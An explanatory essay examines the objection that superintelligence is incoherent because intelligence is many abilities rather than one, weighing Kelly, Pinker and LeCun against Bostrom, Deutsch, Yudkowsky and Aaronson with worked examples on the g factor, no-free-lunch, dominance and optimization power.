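# The objection that intelligence is not one general thing, so superintelligence is incoherent

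## What the objection says and the terms it turns on

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some researchers expect AI systems to reach that level, and much of the worry about catastrophic risk from AI concerns what such systems might do. One objection is that the idea of superintelligence is itself incoherent. The objectors hold that intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, not one general thing that a mind can have more or less of, so the claim that a machine is "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning. If they are right, there is little point in estimating when superintelligence will arrive or in planning how to control it.

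In 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, and he called the idea of being "smarter than humans" meaningless. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker raised the same objection in 2018 and again in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun uses a version of it to criticize the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual term for an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept much of the premise but not the whole conclusion.

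### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has four lines:

1. Intelligence consists of many abilities, and a mind can be strong in one and weak in another.
2. So no single scale ranks all minds from less to more intelligent.
3. So "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.
4. So superintelligence, which is supposed to be a mind much smarter than humans, is incoherent.

Hardly anyone disputes the objection's opening claim. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, and a calculator does arithmetic better than anyone but can do nothing else.

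To give a mind one overall score, someone has to list the tasks, measure performance on each and decide how much each one counts. Suppose mind A scores 90 at calculation and 30 at navigation, while mind B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, A leads 60 to 55. If navigation counts double, B leads by about 57 to 50. The scores don't determine which weighting is right. This is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main objection to what they call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, along one line. They argue that any formula that yields a precise score has a rival that is about as plausible and yields a very different one. They add that a single score loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations among abilities are weak. Where abilities rise and fall together closely, most sensible weightings will produce nearly the same ranking. How closely they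 do so in people, animals and AI systems has to be measured.

The next step in the objection, from "no single scale" to "no clear meaning", is more about the word "smarter" than about minds. Someone could accept that no scale ranks every pair of minds and still think that some minds are clearly smarter than others. So whether intelligence lies on a single scale is a separate question from whether superintelligence is incoherent if it does not.

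The economist Robin Hanson starts from much the same premise as the objection but reaches a different conclusion. In a remark quoted by Brundage (2015) in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the best-known book on the subject, Hanson says "intelligence" is just a name for being better at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so there is "no one place to improve it". He concludes that a single AI project is unlikely to improve its system vastly faster than the rest of the world improves. He doubts how fast one project could advance, but assumes that "better at many mental tasks" makes sense.

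### What "incoherent" can mean

The word "incoherent" covers at least four complaints, and an argument that supports one of them may do nothing for the others.

The most radical version of the objection is that "superintelligence" is meaningless, like "north of the North Pole". To defend this version, an objector has to show that every proposed definition is empty or circular. Pinker raises this kind of objection when he says that "smarter than humans in every way" leaves "smarter" unexplained.

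A milder complaint is that nobody can measure intelligence. Kelly notes that zoologists have many metrics for many types of animal cognition but no single metric for intelligence. That may well be so, but people could tell hot from cold long before anyone built a thermometer, and "hotter" was meaningful even then. The lack of a metric does undermine forecasts that intelligence will grow exponentially over time. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, plotting that growth as a curve presupposes a linear ordering of intelligence on the vertical axis.

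A clear idea can still describe something impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine, which physics rules out. To show that superintelligence is impossible, an objector would need a theorem, a law of nature or an engineering limit, such as a trade-off that prevents any one system from being good at everything.

Finally, superintelligence might be possible but unlikely. Chilson and Schwitzgebel come closest to this view. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman strengths with odd deficits, and they consider this much likelier than a system that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual tasks. They argue that AI systems have a different architecture from ours, so people will probably keep some advantages as long as that difference lasts.

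These complaints do not add up to one strong case, because the charge of meaninglessness contradicts the last two. A claim must mean something before it can be improbable, and anyone who predicts that no machine will ever do everything better than people must already understand what such a machine would be. Aaronson likewise argues that once we can describe something that would plainly count as superintelligence, whether anyone can build it is an engineering question and no longer a philosophical one.

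### How Good and Bostrom define superintelligence

The modern idea of superintelligence goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares intellectual activities and does not mention a quantity called intelligence. Good's next argument uses only one of these activities, designing machines. Because this is intellectual work, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

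The philosopher Nick Bostrom has offered two definitions. The earlier one, from Bostrom (1998), *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. An intellect that is far ahead in only some fields does not qualify. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

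The later definition, from Bostrom (2014), *Superintelligence*, is the standard one. An intellect counts as a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition drops the word "smarter", the objection's main target, and compares performance domain by domain. "Greatly", "virtually all" and "of interest" are loose terms, so two readers could disagree about whether a given system qualified, but a term with disputed borderline cases can also have clear cases.

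Kelly did not invent the single line, since Bostrom uses it too. One passage of the book compares AI development to a train that may rush through "Humanville Station" without stopping, and a railway track has only one dimension. In another, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, machines start far below the human baseline, reach parity with it and go on to exceed the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom also suggests, as Brundage reports, that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is likely to be smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. That picture comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essay *My Childhood Role Model* has a diagram with a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein crowded near the left end of a long horizontal line. To compare two gaps, we need distances as well as a ranking, and so something like a unit.

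*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary, lays out three kinds of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes elsewhere in the same book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work that divides into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, though it is not necessarily faster or better at other tasks. Each kind suits different tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a single line of intelligence. The objection therefore applies fairly to Bostrom's imagery, but the wording of the definition does not depend on that imagery.

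Other writers noticed the difficulty before Kelly did. Shanahan (2012) takes the term "AI+" from the philosopher David Chalmers, who uses it to mean an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Shanahan says his own usage "makes less appeal to a notional scale of intelligence".

### Three senses of "general intelligence"

Much of the disagreement arises because "general intelligence" can refer to a statistical pattern in test scores, to the breadth of what a mind can do, or to competence at every possible problem.

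The statistical pattern is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the *g factor* summarises this tendency. For example, a large group of people might take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation, with a correlation of 0.6 between each pair of tests, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If we rescale the scores so that each test has a variance, or spread, of 1, the total variance is 3. To compute g, we find the weighted sum of the three scores that captures as much of this variance as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Because the correlations are all equal, the best weights are also equal, at 1/√3 each.

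The unweighted sum of the three scores has a variance of 3 × 1 for the tests themselves plus 6 × 0.6 for the three pairs, each counted twice, or 6.6 in total. The weights divide this by 3, which gives 2.2, or 73% of the total variance of 3. Statisticians call the weighted sum the first principal component and its variance the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. For *n* tests that all correlate at *r*, the eigenvalue is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, here 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2.

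If the three tests were uncorrelated, the eigenvalue would be 1 and the share 33%, so the baseline for the 73% is 33%, not zero. The share also depends on the number of tests. Ten tests that correlate at 0.6 give 64%, and the share falls towards 60% as more are added. Factor analysis, a related method, sets aside the variance specific to each test. In this example it yields a factor that correlates at about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) with every test and accounts for 60% of the total variance.

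None of this shows that a single mechanism in the brain produces the pattern. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson devised a model that has no general ability but gives the same patterns of correlation as a factor model, as *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* explains. Suppose there are 1,000 small abilities that vary independently, and each test draws on 600 of them at random. Any two tests will then share about 360. If every ability counts equally, the correlation between the two tests is 360/600, or 0.6. The matrix and the 73% are the same as before, but the cause is now the overlap between the tests.

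The statistician Cosma Shalizi and a critic who writes as Dalliard have argued over what follows from this. According to the discussion in *g a statistical myth*, they agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that mental tests correlate positively and give fairly consistent results, and that there might be no single underlying factor. Dalliard points to some evidence against models without a common factor, so what causes the correlations remains an open question that mathematics alone cannot settle.

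The factor g is computed from correlations across a population, so one mind taken alone has no g, and a factor computed from human scores does not automatically extend to a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of language models that score above the human average on IQ tests. Such scores may go along with a wider set of capacities in people but might go along with very little else in a machine.

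*Breadth* is the range of different tasks that one system can do or learn to do, and it is what AI researchers usually mean by general intelligence. Bostrom describes general intelligence as common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. The chess computer Deep Blue was very good at chess but had almost no breadth. It could not have found its way to city hall, just as a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move even with the board in view of its camera. Breadth comes in degrees, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit apes with a good deal of it even though apes are bad at spelling. Breadth does not require a high g or a single mechanism. A system built from a thousand unrelated modules would be broad if the modules covered enough different tasks, so the premise that intelligence is many abilities is no evidence against breadth.

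The remaining sense is competence at every possible problem. Pinker takes many descriptions of AGI to mean a kind of omniscient and omnipotent power to solve anything, and rejects them for that reason. No such mind can exist, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that no finite entity could achieve every possible goal in every possible environment. But neither Good nor Bostrom sets that standard. Both compare the machine with humans, who also fall short of it, and Bostrom limits the comparison to domains of interest.

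## The case that no mind is general: Pinker, Kelly and LeCun

Pinker, Kelly and LeCun argue that even the human mind, the usual model for AGI, is specialized. Pinker bases his argument on what intelligence is, Kelly on the variety of animal minds, and LeCun on the limits on what a brain can compute.

### Pinker: intelligence as a set of gadgets

Pinker made his case in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and Popular Science adapted the passage as *We're told to fear robots*. He says intelligence is "a contraption of gadgets", meaning software modules that hold or acquire knowledge of how to pursue various goals in various domains. People have gadgets for finding food, charming mates and bringing up children. A computer may share some human abilities, such as recognizing faces, and have others that people lack, such as simulating the climate. Pinker rejects the picture of intelligence as a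 "wish-granting potion" that people have more of than animals and that a future AI will have more of than people.

The argument behind the metaphor is that different problems need different knowledge, which a real mind has to get by engaging with the world one domain at a time. Only an imaginary being like Laplace's demon, which knows the position and motion of every particle, could calculate everything from a single starting point. Running an algorithm faster does not supply missing facts. Pinker therefore calls it nonsensical to ask when an AI will "exceed human-level intelligence", and says that the concept of AGI is "barely coherent". The AI systems of the time seemed to fit his account. For example, one photo-captioning program described an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac.

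This is a good argument against omniscience but a weaker one against breadth, because a mind that learns one domain at a time can still learn a great many, as people do.

In his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, Pinker accepts the g factor as a real statistical variable, which he says aggregates many contributors to the brain's efficiency, such as cortical thickness and the speed of neural transmission. He compares it to horsepower, which is meaningful but doesn't explain how cars move. An engineer can't simply add horsepower to a car and has to improve its engine. Likewise, nobody can build a superintelligence by adding more of whatever IQ tests measure. The comparison is a good argument against treating g as a mechanism, but it doesn't show that having more intelligence is meaningless, since some cars do have more horsepower than others.

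Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent, for example, depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose and whether it is playing under professional or college rules. He adds that goals have to come from outside the system and that no physical system can foresee everything. He concludes that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that engineers will produce only "better and better gadgets".

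The last step does not follow from the definition. A coach who has read both rule books can plan for either game, and could also work out how to lose on purpose, so one mind can produce different strategies for different goals. To get from many goals to many intelligences, Pinker would need to show that skill with one goal or environment carries over poorly to others. He offers the example of Einstein, whose ideas about world government were much less impressive than his physics. But researchers have to measure how well skills carry over in general.

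### Deutsch's reply from universal computation

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argued against Pinker in Walker's podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch starts from the universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. An ordinary laptop closely approximates one, except that its memory is finite and it will eventually break down. A universal Turing machine can compute the same functions as a universal quantum computer, which Deutsch proved can perform any computation that a physical object can perform. Since a brain is a physical object, some program must exist that would make a computer an AGI, even if nobody yet knows how to write it.

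Pinker granted that a universal machine could in theory converse in any language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby, given arbitrary time and computing power. That is hard to reconcile with calling AGI incoherent. His main objection in the conversation was practical. He said that "specialisation is just so much more efficient" and asked why anyone would want a single machine that could both fly people across the Atlantic and do brain surgery.

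Deutsch answered with the example of washing machines, whose electronics half a century ago were custom circuits that could do nothing else. General-purpose chips then became so cheap that manufacturers found it easier to program them instead. Pinker pointed out that nobody should try to run a modern video game on a washing machine's chip, because games need specialized graphics hardware. Both examples are sound, and together they suggest that the efficiency of specialization depends on the task and on prices.

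Deutsch also argued for breadth on the grounds that no one can say in advance what knowledge a hard problem will require. No one in 1900 who was asked how to generate plentiful electricity would have mentioned the uranium atom, but a machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that a machine for solving such problems would need "no constraints on knowledge", and asked why it should also need freedom to choose its goals. That may be a good question about safety, but a machine with a fixed goal and no limits on its subject matter would still be very broad.

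Pinker restated his position in September 2026, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, after the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a debate. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pinker describes every intelligent system as a mechanism that can solve some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. This version is easier to defend than "barely coherent", but it rules out less. A system could be bad at some problems and have to run experiments, yet still greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest.

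### Kelly: no ladder of minds

Kelly argues in The Technium that if intelligence were a single dimension, we should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale from least to most intelligent. He finds no scientific evidence of such an order. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which is far beyond any person, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks the idea of a ladder of intelligence comes from an older mistake, the ladder of evolution, which puts fish at the bottom and humans at the top. Every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so he considers bacteria and cockroaches as highly evolved as people.

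The point about evolution is true, but it doesn't show much about minds. Cheetahs and tortoises have been evolving for the same length of time, and cheetahs are still faster. The squirrel is better evidence, because it shows that a mind can be far behind ours overall and still beat us at something.

Kelly replaces the ladder with a space of many dimensions. Each type of cognition is a continuum, each mind combines many of them, and human minds occupy one corner of the space. He expects engineers to build minds elsewhere in it, just as they built aircraft with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping ones. He predicts hundreds of new species of thinking that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman. They will exceed us in many dimensions, but none will be better than us at everything we do.

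Kelly's reason is a rule of engineering: "You can't have a general multi-purpose unit outperform specialized functions." Like a Swiss Army knife, a general mind would do many things passably and none of them very well. He points out that 200 years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

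That is a fair observation about physical machines, but computers differ because new software can give them a new function. Kelly replies that universality assumes unlimited memory and time, which real computers lack. He concludes that only something very like brain tissue could think in a very human-like way at a practical speed. Even if he is right, a machine could get better results than people by thinking differently, as his own comparison with aircraft suggests.

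*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay written in reply to Kelly and the writer Erik Hoel, accepts that nothing can be the best at everything but denies that this must keep an AI below human level at the skills that matter for influencing the world. Human brains face limits that have little to do with thinking. Heads have to fit through the birth canal, neurons much smaller than ours would misfire at random, and brains evolved to cope with metabolism, disease and group politics. An artificial system could avoid many of these limits. Hoel imagines mental abilities as sliders, where raising one mostly lowers others, but the essay notes that people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. These arguments don't prove that anyone can build a machine that outperforms people across the board, but they do show that trade-offs between abilities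 need not become limiting at the human level.

Kelly also argues that no dimension of intelligence is infinite, and asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. His own examples show that we are not at the maximum on some dimensions, since he calls a calculator "a genius in math" and says Google's memory already exceeds ours. On the others, we can't infer how close we are to a limit from the fact that one exists.

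Kelly begins by claiming that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, but ends by treating superhuman AI as an unlikely event. He says he could be wrong, that someone might discover a universal metric for intelligence, and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is "greater than zero". He also supports work on making AI friendly.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized and its generality is "simply an illusion". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he used chess as an example. Playing well requires searching a branching tree of possible moves, and people lack the speed and memory to search much of it. LeCun also cited Moravec's paradox,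 noting that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean an architecture that can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He said that brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He agreed that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

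LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say they are not confusing the two ideas, because humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that it would make little difference if they were. With finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and we feel general because we can't see our blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. A program that plays much better than Carlsen is not particularly hard to write, so in their view he is good only by human standards, and humans are bad at chess.

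The two sides use standards at opposite extremes. Hassabis's is too easy to meet, because the chip in Deutsch's washing machine could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory. The paper's standard is so strict that no possible mind could meet it, so it can't distinguish a human from an octopus. Breadth, meaning the range of tasks a mind can learn with realistic resources, falls between the two. By that measure, Carlsen's losses to computers matter little, because a chess program has almost no breadth.

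### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to a piece of mathematics. The no-free-lunch theorem says that, averaged equally over all possible problems, no search or learning method beats any other. David Wolpert and William Macready published the version for search in 1997. It concerns a finite set of candidate solutions, where a problem is any way of giving each candidate a score from a finite list. Call such a problem *f*. A search method examines *m* different candidates and can use the scores it has seen so far to choose the next one. For any two methods *a* and *b*, and any sequence of scores *d*, the theorem states that

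Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where each sum runs over every possible *f*. In words, if all problems count equally, every method has the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores.

Suppose, for example, that there are three boxes, each either empty or holding a prize, and we may open two. There are eight possible arrangements. Whichever two boxes we open, both will be empty in exactly two arrangements, so every method finds a prize in the other six.

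Now suppose the world has some structure, and whenever a box holds a prize, all the boxes to its right do too. That leaves four arrangements: no prizes, a prize in the right-hand box, prizes in the two right-hand boxes, and prizes in all three. Opening the two boxes on the right finds a prize in three of the four, while opening the two on the left finds one in only two. The theorem still holds across all eight arrangements, but we can't use it to choose a method for these four.

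The full set of problems is almost entirely noise. Of all strings of 1,000 ones and zeros, fewer than one in 1,000 can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short programs. Methods that do equally well on average over all strings are therefore being compared mainly on strings with almost no pattern to find. The real world is full of patterns, and a method that exploits them can do better than chance on a very wide range of real problems.

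Yudkowsky made this argument against the AI researcher François Chollet, who had cited the theorem as proof that general intelligence does not exist. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) compares several ways of predicting coin flips. The narrowest rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession updates on the flips it has seen. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails the probability is 151/227, or about 67%. Within a couple of hundred flips it does about as well as the first rule on the 0.73 coin, and it can adapt to a coin with any other bias.

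A person can also notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable pattern and favors those with short programs, is the most general in this order, but nobody could run it. If the flips turned out to be pure noise, none of these methods would do much worse than guessing 50% every time, so the extra generality does little harm.

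Yudkowsky calls this ordering informal, and it has exceptions. For example, most people would probably estimate a coin's bias less accurately than Laplace's formula does. But the ordering gives "more general" a clear enough meaning without requiring anyone to solve every possible problem. Yudkowsky's example is that humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon. Our way of solving problems still works there because the Moon follows the same physical laws as the Earth.

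### A superhuman goal without generality

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem fairly when they reject definitions of AGI that cover literally anything computable. They argue separately that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so one that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. They conclude that we should not ask the same AI to predict the shapes of proteins and fold laundry, and cite the success of AlphaFold, which was built specifically for the protein task.

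The budget argument is strongest when tasks have nothing in common, but a system that needs arithmetic for 100 jobs only has to learn it once. The paper acknowledges that training on several tasks can help when they share structure and hurt when they compete for capacity. Some large models send each query to a specialized part of the network. This is evidence for specialization, as the paper says, but the whole network is still one system that can do many things. A broad system could also be worse than AlphaFold at protein folding and still be better at it than every human.

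The paper also endorses the bitter lesson, Richard Sutton's observation that general methods which use more computing power have beaten methods built on human expertise. It treats this as compatible with specialization, because a system might need less and less built-in knowledge about proteins and still benefit from working only on proteins.

They want to replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and learn useful tasks that people can't do at all. They would measure progress by how quickly it learns new skills. They prefer this to OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because they argue that testing for that would take an endless list of benchmarks. Their measure has the same weighting problem as any other single score,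 because a system may learn some skills quickly and others slowly. They also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

This goal is strikingly ambitious. The paper denies that humans are general and rejects the word "general" for machines, yet it asks for a system that could learn to beat us at anything we do. This is not quite Bostrom's superintelligence, since the system doesn't have to master all human tasks at once, and the authors expect to combine specialists rather than build one mind that does everything. But if it existed, its owners could make many copies and train each on a different task. Bostrom might not count the result as a single intellect, but it would outperform people at every task for which someone had trained a copy.

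## The reply that superintelligence needs no single scale

We can often tell that one thing is better than another without agreeing on an overall score. If one flat is cheaper, larger, quieter and closer to work than another, it is the better flat, even for two people who disagree about how much quiet matters. Similarly, one mind *dominates* another if it is better at every ability being compared. If a machine could dominate people in this sense, "smarter than humans" would have a clear meaning in at least that case, however many separate abilities there are.

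### Dominance

Here are some invented scores for a person and two AI systems.

| | Mathematics | Planning | Persuasion | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| System A | 150 | 120 | 300 | 110 |
| System B | 500 | 500 | 500 | 60 |

We can give each mind a single score by taking a weighted average of its scores on every ability, using positive weights that add up to 1. The person always averages 100. System A always averages more than 110, because that is its lowest score. People who choose different weights may disagree about how far ahead A is, but they will all find that it is ahead.

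Whether System B beats the person depends on the weights. If navigation has weight *w*, B averages 500(1 − *w*) + 60*w*, or 500 − 440*w*. This is above the person's 100 as long as *w* is below 10/11, or about 91%, so B wins on most weightings and loses on a few extreme ones. If we instead rank minds by their weakest ability, B loses to the person because it scores 60 and the person scores 100, while A still wins.

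Systems A and B are also hard to rank against each other. With equal weights B leads 390 to 170, but A's lowest score is higher than B's. Mathematicians call a ranking like this, which orders some pairs but not others, a partial order. If intelligence consists of many abilities, we have a partial order at worst, and "smarter" is still meaningful for pairs like A and the person.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 reply to Kelly from Princeton's CITP, uses baseball to argue that one person can be better than another at a job that takes many different abilities. Playing center field takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting, and every major-league center fielder is vastly better at it than the essay's author because they are far better at each of these skills. The essay adds that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's "heresies" were true,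 since a machine doesn't have to think like us or improve without limit to outperform us. It predicts that machines will overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, so there may be no particular day on which they become smarter.

One commenter objected that we know which skills make up center field but are less sure which ones make up intelligence. The objection is fair, because dominance depends on which abilities are on the list. Adding abilities can destroy dominance but never create it. If we add sonar, people no longer dominate bats, and with a long enough list nobody would dominate anybody. Bostrom's definition avoids this by requiring superiority in "virtually all domains of interest", which allows a few exceptions and leaves out abilities that nobody cares about. System B, which fails on one ability in four, probably wouldn't qualify.

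### Power to steer outcomes

For questions about risk, what a system can bring about matters more than whether we call it intelligent. A system that is poor at navigation but far better than people at planning and persuasion could still matter a great deal, since it could pay someone else to navigate. In the comments on Aaronson's first debate with Pinker, Joshua Zelinsky pointed out that an AI which can't write novels or make careful political calculations could still do enormous damage.

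The science communicator Robert Miles answered Pinker in the video *A Response to Steven Pinker on AI*. In the podcast interview *51. AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*, Byford and Miles (2021) discuss a related idea, that general AI can be thought of as narrow AI whose input is the world. A chess program takes in the position on a board and picks a move, while a general system would take in the state of the world and pick an action. Such a system would be no less capable if Pinker called it one more gadget, as he fairly could.

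Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how strongly a system steers outcomes toward a goal. We need to know how the system ranks the possible outcomes, and we need some way to count them. Then we find the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the target is half as large. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the score is 2 bits. An outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits. A one-in-a-trillion outcome scores about 40 bits, and Yudkowsky notes that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

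The number depends on a goal and a setting, as Pinker insists it must. Suppose only one of a safe's 1,024 combinations opens it. If I want the safe open and dial that combination, I score 10 bits. If I want it shut and dial the same combination, I score 0, because all 1,024 outcomes are at least as good as that one. If I wanted it open and it had only four combinations, dialing the right one would score 2 bits.

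But once we fix the goal and the setting, we can compare any two systems, and then do the same for another goal. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means hitting small targets in many settings without using too many resources. We would need weights again to combine the results from all those settings into one score. So optimization power gives us something like the table above, with a column for each goal and setting, rather than a single scale of intelligence.

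One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that wealth and power also help people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence isn't simply the number of bits a system scores in some arbitrary domain. Another commenter complained that the measure ignores the number of attempts. A burglar who tries all 1,024 combinations gets the same 10 bits as one who works out the right combination, which is presumably why Yudkowsky's definition includes the word "efficient".

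Another problem is knowing what a system wants. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, we could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a goal to something only if doing so improves our predictions by more than it complicates our description of the world. He accepts that we can't calculate exact scores for the vast majority of real problems.

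More bits of optimisation power don't always bring much more benefit. The discussion in *How to measure optimisation power* describes a hypothetical problem where solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to get one of these, and another 100 bits would add at most 0.01. This gives skeptics a better argument than incoherence. If many important problems were like this, a superintelligence would have little advantage over us at them, even though the concept would be coherent.

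### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admits he has no principled definition of superintelligence and instead offers the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in any situation but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. After a year, it would have had all the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak.

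If the brain is a kind of computer, such an AI could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to build AI this way, but he chose the example because it assumes only mental abilities that a person has already had. He then adds sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, including Pinker, each able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thinks they would soon become "the predominant intellectual force on earth", and that this is enough to call them superintelligences.

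Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", and that giving bad political advice in seconds instead of years wouldn't make anyone superintelligent. He also cited the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed that the United States threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to a world government. Pinker is right that a fast Einstein would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because he would be far ahead in physics but not in virtually all domains. The objection is weaker against Aaronson's full cast, whose members have very different talents.

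Pinker next argued that a thousandfold increase in speed hardly helps in a search for scientific theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. For example, if each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, someone who could check every theory up to 100 bits long could, with that increase, check those up to about 110. Good scientists succeed by looking among the right tiny fraction of possible theories, and Pinker said this depends on the quality of their intelligence as well as its speed.

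Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". The thought experiment speeds up a simulated Einstein who already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories, but Pinker's arithmetic applies to blind search.

Pinker's best argument is that experiments take time, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Suppose a ten-year project consists of one year of waiting for experiments and nine years of thinking. Thinking a thousand times faster would cut the project to just over a year, making it only about ten times faster. But the limit varies from one problem to another. Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, argued that the theoretical basis for special relativity was in place by 1862, 43 years before Einstein published it. If so, the theory was delayed because nobody had thought of it, and a faster thinker could have saved decades.

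The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a different doubt in the same comments. If a mediocre physicist of 1910 were sped up a thousandfold, we would expect thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. So speed may have little to do with genius, and we can't be confident that Einstein would have achieved much more with a thousand years. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but considers it a radical position that needs an argument. Even Davis thinks that a sped-up Einstein might have written the great papers of 1905 within a day and reached general relativity within a week, which would put him far beyond any human physicist even if he achieved little afterwards.

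### Pinker's clarification

The debate continued a month later in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022). The writer Sarah Constantin had asked why g, which Pinker accepts as a real statistical variable, couldn't still make sense somewhat beyond the human range. Pinker answered that g measures differences among people and is irrelevant to AI. If superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, he said, we would have had it since the 1970s, when simple programs could already recall strings of digits far better than any person. That is a sound reason not to define superintelligence by IQ, but neither Good nor Bostrom defines it that way.

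Pinker then clarified what he meant by "incoherent". He granted that we could define superintelligence and even recognize it if we saw it, but denied that this makes it "coherent in the sense of being physically realizable". He compared it to Superman. Anyone can define superpowers as flight, X-ray vision and so on, but no single physiology provides them all, and we will almost certainly never meet someone who has them. We build separate machines that fly or see with X-rays, each with its own technology.

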